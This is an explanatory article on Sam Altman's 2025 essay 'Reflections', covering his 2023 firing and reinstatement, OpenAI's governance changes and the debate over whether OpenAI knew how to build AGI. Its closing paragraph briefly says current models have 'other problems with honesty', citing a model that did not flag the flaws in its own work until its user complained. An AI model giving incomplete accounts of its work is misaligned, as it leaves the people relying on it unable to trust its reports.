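# Sam Altman's "Reflections" (January 2025) on OpenAI's history, Altman's firing and building AGI

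## What the post says and when it was written

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, published the essay *Reflections* on his personal blog on 5 January 2025. In it, he looks back over the company's first nine years, including the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired him and then took him back. He also looks ahead to machines that can do most human work and to others that go well beyond it. Most of the later argument is about a few sentences in the essay, so their exact wording matters.

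Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, while running the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and became its chief executive in 2019. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research lab with no products and relied on donations, including $137 million in cash. By 2019 its leaders had decided that the most advanced AI would need far more computing power than donors could pay for, and they estimated the cost at around $10 billion. OpenAI (2024) wrote in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that they responded by creating a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit.

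The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. Most of its directors were independent and held no shares, and their job was to serve OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. This let four directors fire the head of a company that investors valued at about $80 billion. The structure has since changed. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the arrangement in place since October 2025, in which the nonprofit controls a public benefit corporation and initially held 26% of its shares.

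OpenAI usually defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Chess programs have long beaten people at chess, but an AGI could also, in Time's examples, run a complex coding project from start to finish or use biology to solve an engineering problem. OpenAI has also used the looser phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Time describes a third definition, in an unpublished agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. Under that definition, AGI would reportedly be achieved once a system could earn the early investors their maximum profit, then $100 billion.

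Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in a 2014 book. An AI agent is a more modest system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, perhaps for days at a time.

### The text

Altman opens by noting that ChatGPT turned two a little over a month earlier and that OpenAI has moved to "the next paradigm of models that can do complex reasoning." He writes that getting closer to AGI makes this a good time to take stock, though there is "still so much we don't know". He and the other founders started OpenAI because they believed AGI was possible and could be the most impactful technology in human history. Very few people cared at the time, and those who did mostly thought OpenAI had no chance.

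Altman writes that in 2022 OpenAI was "a quiet research lab" working on a project temporarily called "Chat With GPT-3.5". It already had a commercial product, which it had built around 2020 to show that its technology could earn money. Staff had noticed that developers enjoyed talking to the model in the "playground", a test page for OpenAI's programming interface. They thought a demo of the same experience would show people something about the future and help make the models better and safer. OpenAI released the demo as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Altman writes that he had always expected AI to reach a tipping point, without knowing what it would be, and was surprised that it turned out to be ChatGPT.

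Altman then describes building a company "almost from scratch" in two years, with no handbook and with mistakes to correct along the way. "Conflicts and misunderstanding abound," he writes. He calls these years the most rewarding of his life and also the most unpleasant, especially the last two.

Altman then describes how he "got fired by surprise on a video call" while in a Las Vegas hotel room. The board announced the firing right after the call ended. He writes that nobody around him could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. He offers no explanation himself and doesn't mention the reason the board gave publicly. He says that, in his opinion, the affair was "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people", himself included. He wishes he had done things differently, but doesn't say which things, and writes that he learned the value of a board with "diverse viewpoints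 and broad experience".

Altman then gives thanks, and a long footnote singles out Ron Conway, a venture capitalist, and Brian Chesky, who runs Airbnb. He is "reasonably confident OpenAI would have fallen apart without their help" and says they stopped him from making several mistakes. He doesn't list the mistakes, but one was probably starting a new AI company. That was his first impulse, and the two men helped talk him out of it, according to *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI* (Rogelberg, 2025). The footnote gives them much more credit than Altman did at the time. In the message to staff that OpenAI published on 29 November 2023, he thanked Chesky in the same sentence as three other helpers and didn't mention Conway.

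Altman writes that after the crisis everyone got back to work "in a more cohesive and positive way". OpenAI grew from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million. Some colleagues left and became competitors, and he attributes this largely to the speed of growth. He does not mention that the leaders of a safety team were among those who left in 2024. He also briefly addresses critics, writing that when a company leads an important industry, "lots of people attack it for all sorts of reasons", especially its rivals.

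The founders had expected to do great research but had "no idea" that they would have to build a product company or would need "such a crazy amount of capital". Altman also restates OpenAI's policy of releasing AI systems gradually. He says this is the best way to make them safe because it gives society time to adapt and lets the company learn from their use.

The sentences that made the news come near the end. Altman writes that OpenAI is "now confident we know how to build AGI", at least as the company has "traditionally understood" the term. He claims to know a method, but he doesn't say that OpenAI has built an AGI, give a date for one, or explain which traditional understanding he means. His forecast for 2025 is that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", with a material effect on what companies produce. The words "may" and "first" soften this forecast, and the quotation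 marks around "join the workforce" are Altman's own.

Altman writes that OpenAI is "beginning to turn our aim" past AGI and towards true superintelligence. He says superintelligent tools "could massively accelerate scientific discovery and innovation" and so bring abundance and prosperity. He also claims, without hedging, that "With superintelligence, we can do anything else." He grants that this sounds like science fiction, but he is "pretty confident" that within a few years everyone will see what OpenAI sees, including the need "to act with great care" while spreading the benefits widely. He therefore concludes that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company."

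### The five days in November 2023

Altman's account of the firing describes few events. On the evening of Thursday 16 November 2023, an OpenAI co-founder texted to ask him to join a video call the next day. Also that Thursday, according to the timeline in Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023), OpenAI reportedly lined up Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, to replace him.

The call took place on Friday the 17th. OpenAI (2023) then announced publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had thereby hindered the board's work. The statement gave no examples. It also announced that Murati would become interim chief executive and that Greg Brockman, another co-founder, would step down as chairman of the board but remain an employee. Brockman quit that evening. Four directors remained: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the head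 of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Microsoft, which had billions of dollars in the company, learned the news about a minute before everyone else.

Altman tried to negotiate his return over the weekend but failed. The board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Axios dates this to Monday the 20th, but *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates it to Sunday the 19th, as do most accounts. Microsoft meanwhile announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research unit.

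On Monday, OpenAI staff told the directors in an open letter, "you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI," and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. About 500 people had signed when City AM published *OpenAI employees threaten mass exodus unless board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman three days earlier, also signed and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the removal, which left three directors holding out.

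Late on Tuesday, 21 November 2023, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return under a new initial board. Reports such as PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023) followed on the 22nd. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had fired Altman to keep his seat. Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November without a place on the board, and in December the new directors chose the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened.

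### January 2025

The "next paradigm" in Altman's opening lines had arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, to train o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Its accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent on each question. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, with a single attempt at each. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12%.

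A successor, o3, followed on 20 December 2024, sixteen days before the essay. The timing was good for OpenAI. A month earlier, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* (2024), people in the field had been wondering whether progress from ever larger models was slowing. The new model did so well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how a system copes with unfamiliar tasks, that some observers asked whether it was AGI. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained the model on part of the benchmark's public material, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called the result a breakthrough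 but did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed at some very easy tasks.

On 27 December, a week after announcing o3, OpenAI set out a plan to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, because investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. The nonprofit would get shares in the new corporation and run charitable projects. Time pointed out that the nonprofit, which had once tried to fire Altman as chief executive, would also lose control of the company. Altman writes in the essay about the need for capital and "a stronger system of governance", but doesn't mention this plan.

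Bloomberg Businessweek published a long interview with Altman by Josh Tyrangiel on the same Sunday as the essay. Altman closes the essay by thanking Tyrangiel "for sort of prompting this". The interview took place before the o3 announcement, according to VentureBeat (2025).

According to Time, Altman was more specific and blunter in the interview than in the essay. He expected AGI "probably" within Donald Trump's term as president, a date the essay doesn't give, but complained that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". He named one regret about November 2023, which was initially saying he would return only if the whole board quit. He was also harsher about the essay's "well-meaning people", speaking of "real deception" on the board's side and saying of its former members, "I had to clean up their mess."

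Most of the first press reports focused on the lines about AGI, agents and superintelligence. VentureBeat quoted all of them the next day, including nearly all of the superintelligence passage, and found online reactions split about evenly between enthusiasts and people who thought OpenAI was "full of it". Some reports dropped Altman's hedges. *OpenAI is ready to focus on 'superintelligence', boss Sam Altman says* (Landi, 2025) described OpenAI as "already capable of building" AGI, and *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025* (Jackson, 2025) changed "beginning to turn our aim" to the company's "primary focus for the coming year". Rogelberg wrote an entire article about the footnote on Chesky and Conway. Time covered both the forecasts and the firing on 8 January. By then, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a regular critic of OpenAI, had published a rebuttal, *Sam Altman thinks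 that AGI is basically a solved problem*.

OpenAI's own staff had helped to build excitement about AGI. Two days before the essay, Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at the company, posted that he missed doing research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence." More hints from employees followed, and by the third week of January there were rumours that OpenAI already had AGI. Fortune (2025) reported on the 20th that Altman had denied them. He said that the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold.

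## Whether the firing was a failure of governance, and whose

Altman calls his firing "a big failure of governance" and includes himself among those who failed, but names no one else. Elsewhere he has blamed inexperienced directors who acted under pressure and explained very little. The directors who fired him blame Altman, saying he misled them and resisted their oversight. Altman has also described another failure, in which the board had the legal right to fire him but couldn't enforce its decision. These accounts could all be true, and there is good evidence for each.

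Much of that evidence comes from Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, saying that Altman and Brockman had abandoned the charity's mission to enrich themselves, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026. Musk wanted both men removed from their posts, so his lawyers had reason to make Altman look like a liar. Sutskever said his OpenAI stake was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason to protect the company, while Murati now has her own AI startup. Their testimony is most convincing where it goes against those interests, as when Sutskever criticized Altman and Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay.

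### The complaints about Altman

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He said in an October 2025 deposition that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Departures gave him his chance, shrinking the board from nine members to six in about a year, and the remaining directors couldn't agree on whom to add.

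Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) also reports that they requested it. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should fire him. He kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

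Some of the directors' complaints were specific. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. And they were surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he didn't benefit from it.

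The release of ChatGPT was another grievance. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Altman told Bloomberg Businessweek that he had "a different memory and interpretation" of the episode.

The dispute that led to the crisis was about Toner. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Fortune (2024) reported her account that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out. Sutskever also objected to the paper. He testified that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported her removal. So the complaint is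 mainly about Altman's methods, and he has partly conceded it. In the Bloomberg interview he said he had had issues with "various board members", who were "not happy" with how he had tried to get them "off the board".

At trial, Toner said the board fired Altman over "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described a "toxic culture" in which others at the company copied his dishonesty. Murati, who had worked under Altman and wasn't a director, said he was at times deceptive with her and others. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)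 reports that her main worry was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person."

Altman denied all of this under oath. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, as quoted in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). He said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings". Under cross-examination he wouldn't agree that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

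Altman won Musk's lawsuit without the court deciding whether he had been honest with his board. On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The jurors answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. A verdict on the merits might not have settled whether Altman had been honest with the board either, because the central claim was that he and Brockman had breached a charitable trust.

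### The complaints about the board

The best independent support for Altman's account comes from WilmerHale, the law firm that the new directors hired. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and didn't foresee that it would destabilize OpenAI. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

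WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid, accurately described its reasons for firing him. The summary does not state whether the accusation was true.

OpenAI's defenders have emphasized another finding, that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This counts against the popular theory that Sutskever had seen a frightening new system. But it separates trust from safety more sharply than the directors' complaints do, since two of those complaints were about what Altman had told them, or failed to tell them, about safety approvals. Part-time directors have to rely heavily on a chief executive for that kind of information, so if they stop trusting him, they can't easily oversee safety.

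Sutskever's deposition supports the criticism of the process. He called it "rushed" and said this was because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". His memo also had weaknesses that an inquiry might have exposed. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. One passage gave a damaging account of Altman's departure from Y Combinator, which Murati said she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo suggested people whom the directors might want to interview, but he didn't speak to several of them himself and didn't remember discussing it with the board. He had also accused Altman of misleading Murati about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review.

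He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." But he didn't withdraw the accusation, and he had witnessed some of what he reported. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The memo's reliance on Murati is also less of a problem because she repeated the general charge under oath in 2026, though the accounts of individual episodes still depend largely on her word.

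Murati's account doesn't fully support either side. She thought Altman was deceptive, yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said. Sutskever, who changed sides, similarly said he signed the staff letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the firing, a serious misjudgement by someone who worked with them every day.

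The directors' conduct over the weekend also suggests that they had no workable plan. Sutskever testified that they talked to Anthropic about a merger that would put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea and recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive", but the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. He also remembered executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and Toner replying that this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever and Altman both disagreed with her, but Altman told Bloomberg that he respected her for it and that the old board had acted out of "misplaced but genuine conviction". He probably means the same thing when he writes of "well-meaning people" in the essay.

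### Whether anyone could get answers

Altman writes in "Reflections" that nobody could get "satisfactory answers" about the firing, a claim that is well supported for that weekend. The board's announcement gave no examples, and even Murati, whom the directors had chosen to replace him, had to press them for more detail.

By January 2025, though, Altman had far more information. WilmerHale had finished its review ten months earlier, and Toner had publicly given her reasons in May 2024. In the interview published the same day as the essay, Altman named his attempts to remove directors as a likely cause. The sentence is true of the days it describes, but a reader who knew only the essay would think the reasons had remained unknown.

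The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a broader objection in *OpenAI #10*, the week the essay came out. He thought the passage was about as good a statement as anyone could expect from Altman, but that Altman had "a much better idea of what happened than he is letting on." Mowshowitz pointed out that the essay leaves out the attempts to remove directors and the ultimatums. According to Mowshowitz, Altman repeatedly set the board public deadlines, demanded that all the directors resign and made it clear that refusing would destroy OpenAI.

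In the Bloomberg interview, Altman accused the directors of "real deception". He said they had kept telling him on the Sunday that he was coming back, and then announced Emmett Shear as chief executive. Mowshowitz replies that the board still meant to bring Altman back, and appointed Shear because it couldn't meet Altman's deadlines and the company was close to collapse. He adds that Shear was very willing to help Altman return.

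Altman has confirmed part of this. In the Bloomberg interview he said he regretted demanding that the whole board quit, and he testified that its departure was a key condition of his return. His statement about trying to get directors "off the board" addresses the other omission. Mowshowitz goes further, inferring that Altman probably lied to directors about one another to engineer a majority, which agrees with Toner's account.

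Outsiders can't check much of this against the WilmerHale report itself. OpenAI released only its summary, and board chair Bret Taylor told reporters that the old directors had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). In press reporting that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members told the same reporters that doubts about the report might call for another investigation.

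### A board that couldn't fire its chief executive

Altman acknowledged the board's weakness in March 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked whether he trusted himself with the power that AGI would bring. He answered that no one person should have total control. The board "had the legal ability to fire me", he said, but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure." According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he thought he could defend his decision to fight the board, but admitted that it was now harder to "look you in the eye" and say that the board could just fire him. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo played part of this answer to the jury.

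In the same conversation, Altman complained that the board had been too powerful. The directors of an ordinary company usually answer to its shareholders, he said, while a nonprofit's directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves." The two complaints are compatible, because no shareholder could vote the directors out, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its researchers or Microsoft's computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he offered to take in Altman, Brockman and any departing staff to prevent OpenAI's collapse and the loss of Microsoft's investment. The offer also let OpenAI's employees leave together at little risk to themselves, which strengthened their position in bargaining with the board.

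OpenAI's lawyer got Altman to point out that the old board formally made every decision. It fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The old directors also had some say in the choice, and Altman told Fridman that Larry Summers was one of their suggestions. But they were choosing under the threat of collapse, and Altman testified that he wanted new directors who were "stable" and "would work with me". That was reasonable after such a week, but it meant he was setting terms for the choice of a nonprofit board, and one of such a board's main jobs is to judge the chief executive.

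### "A stronger system of governance"

In "Reflections", Altman credits many people with building "a stronger system of governance" after the crisis. OpenAI had added three directors in March 2024: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Fidji Simo, the head of Instacart. Altman rejoined the board at the same time. The company also adopted new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and more board committees.

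These measures address the faults that Altman and Sutskever found in the old board, above all its inexperience. Altman told Fridman that he now wanted directors recruited in groups, so that the board as a whole would know about law, nonprofits and running companies. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Mowshowitz flatly disagreed that the new system was stronger.

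The nonprofit's control of the business, which had made the firing possible, was the bigger test. Nine days before the essay, OpenAI had announced a plan that would have ended that control and left the nonprofit's directors unable to dismiss the head of the company. The plan might have made it easier to raise capital, but it is hard to see it as a stronger check on Altman.

OpenAI dropped that part of the plan on 5 May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the charity. The restructuring went through in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received only 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, so its control depends on a special right to appoint and remove the new corporation's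 directors. On paper, this keeps the power that the old board used in 2023 and gives the nonprofit much more control than the December 2024 plan would have.

In practice, the Foundation and the company are not very separate. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, and Altman was chief executive of both organizations when he testified in May 2026. Molo asked whether he would fire himself from the company if he stepped out of line. Altman was reluctant to answer but eventually said, "I have no present intent of doing so." The question was a little unfair, since dismissing a chief executive is the directors' job, but those directors would be judging a man who also runs the charity that is supposed to oversee the company.

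The two sides at trial also disagreed about whether the nonprofit got a fair price. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert on nonprofit governance. He said the nonprofit had given up significant value in a 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it received in return. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and his opinion relied on facts that Molo asked him to assume. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it couldn't afford. Schizer said a board that did its duty could have got more. Altman argued that he could never have raised $200 billion in donations for a nonprofit. That is surely true, but it doesn't show that the nonprofit got a fair price.

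Nobody knows whether the present board could fire Altman without having to reinstate him. Its directors have more experience than the old ones and know what happened in 2023, so they would probably investigate first and explain their decision better. But OpenAI would still depend on staff who could leave and on investors with far more to lose, since its valuation has risen from about $80 billion to $852 billion. In May 2026 it was also preparing a public offering that could value it at a trillion dollars.

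## Whether OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and whether agents joined the workforce in 2025

When Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI," he may have meant that the company had found a method that would produce AGI with more computing power and a lot of engineering, but no further scientific discovery. Or he may only have meant that it had a promising method and was betting on it. The claim could also be read to mean that OpenAI had a finished system or was close to one, but Altman didn't write that, and two weeks later he denied it.

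Saying you know how to build something usually implies that you already have a method, so the natural claim to test is that OpenAI had one for building AGI. This is difficult to test because Altman didn't describe the method or give any evidence for it.

### The case for the claim in January 2025

Altman hadn't always sounded so sure. In November 2023, Marcus quoted a talk Altman had given in Cambridge in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*. Marcus took Altman to be agreeing with him that AGI would need a new paradigm beyond the large language models behind ChatGPT, which learn mainly by predicting text.

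By January 2025 Altman could argue that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models without making them bigger. A reasoning model such as o1 starts as an ordinary language model. Its developers then give it many problems whose answers a computer can check, for example in mathematics and coding. The model writes out long attempts, and training makes the kinds that succeed more likely. Over many rounds, the model gets better at breaking a problem into steps, catching errors and switching to another approach.

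The o3 results, only three months after o1's release, suggested that this method could improve much further. Besides its high score on the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2%. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that o1 "represents a new scaling paradigm" and that the company was still early in scaling it (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen suggested that reasoning models could drive further progress by producing the data needed to train better successors.

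Later measurements support the view that something important had changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of them, apparently because of reasoning models. So Altman had good grounds for confidence about problems with checkable answers. To extend that confidence to AGI, he also had to assume that the gains would carry over to work that is harder to check, and his critics disputed that assumption.

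### What would count as AGI

Altman's claim also depends on what he meant by AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI usually defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is hard to meet, and much of that work is physical. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, cited problems in robotics when he told interviewers that categorical claims about reaching AGI on current hardware seemed "over the top". Time also cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who collectively gave a 10% chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027.

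Altman set a much lower bar in his Bloomberg interview, saying many people would see an AI as "AGI-ish" if it could do the job of an excellent remote software engineer. Keegan (2025) reports in *Altman* that Altman also admitted he didn't have "deep, precise answers" about how capable or autonomous an AGI must be.

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had another scale, with five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents that act on a user's behalf, innovators that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organization. When Altman published the essay, OpenAI had released a reasoner and was about to release its first general agent. If the top level is AGI, he was claiming to know how to reach the three remaining levels.

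Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI passed the reported $100 billion profit test. OpenAI was far from passing, since it was losing billions of dollars a year and reportedly didn't expect a profit until 2029. The test is also a poor measure of intelligence, because a narrow product could make enough money to pass it, and competition could keep prices too low for a true AGI to do so. Even if OpenAI passed, its board was to decide, at its "reasonable discretion", whether the company had reached "sufficient AGI".

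That clause soon became a problem for the restructuring. OpenAI and Microsoft announced a non-binding memorandum on a new deal in September 2025, as Keegan reported, and signed the final agreement in October. The agreement required an independent expert panel to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI's board could therefore no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring that AGI had been achieved.

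Altman was right to call AGI a "sloppy term", but this weakens his claim that OpenAI knew how to build it, because it is hard to be confident about that if you can't say what would count as AGI.

### Marcus's reply

Marcus's main objection to Altman's claim concerned distribution shift. A model does well on problems similar to those it learned from but is unreliable on unfamiliar ones, and sometimes even small changes make it fail. Marcus traced this objection to his own 1998 work and said a 2024 Apple paper had tested it well.

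He also cited a study based on the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 past problems and made altered versions of 100 of them. For 63, they changed only the variable names, which leaves the answer the same. For the other 37, they also changed the numbers. A model that can solve the problems should do about as well on the altered versions, while one that has memorized the published solutions will probably do worse.

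Marcus wrote that o1 did 30% worse on the altered problems. The published figures show a larger drop, though they are for o1-preview, an early version of the model. It scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 percentage points less on the altered ones, losing almost half its accuracy. The other 18 models also did worse, and for ten of them the drop was statistically significant. This is good evidence that o1-preview relied partly on memory. But the model still solved more than a fifth of the altered problems, and Gulati and colleagues didn't test o3.

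Marcus suspected that o1 succeeded because OpenAI had generated large amounts of extra training data in fields where this is easy, such as mathematics. He wrote that o1 might not be much better than GPT-4 in more open-ended fields. He also complained that OpenAI had provided no clean test of o3 on problems unlike its training material. That was a fair criticism of the ARC-AGI result, given what o3 had trained on. FrontierMath seemed a cleaner test, but Epoch AI, which created it, later acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for it and had access to much of the data.

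Marcus also objected that language models still had poor common sense and still hallucinated, presenting invented facts as true. He blamed the hallucinations on the models' lack of reliable, database-like records. He expected that giving models more time on each question would be too expensive, and too unreliable outside a few fields, to sell well. He didn't rule out that AGI was near, but said he had not seen a "principled solution" to any of these problems.

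Altman himself tried to lower expectations on 20 January 2025 by denying the rumours about AGI and complaining that "Twitter hype is out of control again". Marcus said Altman had "walked it back" and repeated his own correct prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025.

Strictly speaking, Altman hadn't contradicted the essay, in which he claimed only to know how to build AGI. That claim is harder to reconcile with Brown's statement a few days earlier. Brown saw good reasons for optimism but wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain", according to Nolan. If that was true, OpenAI still needed discoveries as well as scale and engineering, and Altman's claim was closer to a bet.

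### What the models of 2026 have settled

In mathematics, the newest models have made Marcus's objection out of date. According to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later and harder version of the puzzles o3 attempted. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath makes the first score less convincing, but it can't explain the second.

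The objection about cost also looks weak, because Latent.Space, a publication for AI engineers, estimated that Astra could do an AI engineer's work for less than $6 an hour.

But mathematics is a field where Marcus expected the method to work, since a computer can check many of the answers. Even software and mathematics don't improve at the same pace. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics tests but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's software engineering index. These scores don't show how well the models handle work in which somebody has to decide what is worth trying and whether it succeeded.

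In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen.

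Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for this and excluded gains from repeated runs. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human technique, but neither model fully matched it. So the models had trouble both coming up with a research idea and carrying one out.

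This is one experiment with one target, and many human researchers would fail to match a successful published technique. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, the result fits the pattern in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Agents now make progress on research tasks when success is easy to verify, but real research is often messier.

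Hallucination has become less of a problem, but the models have other problems with honesty. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, had Claude Fable 5.2 rebuild a difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in work that he thought would have taken people months. The model's failures were in taste and judgment. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and it didn't identify the problem until Mollick complained.

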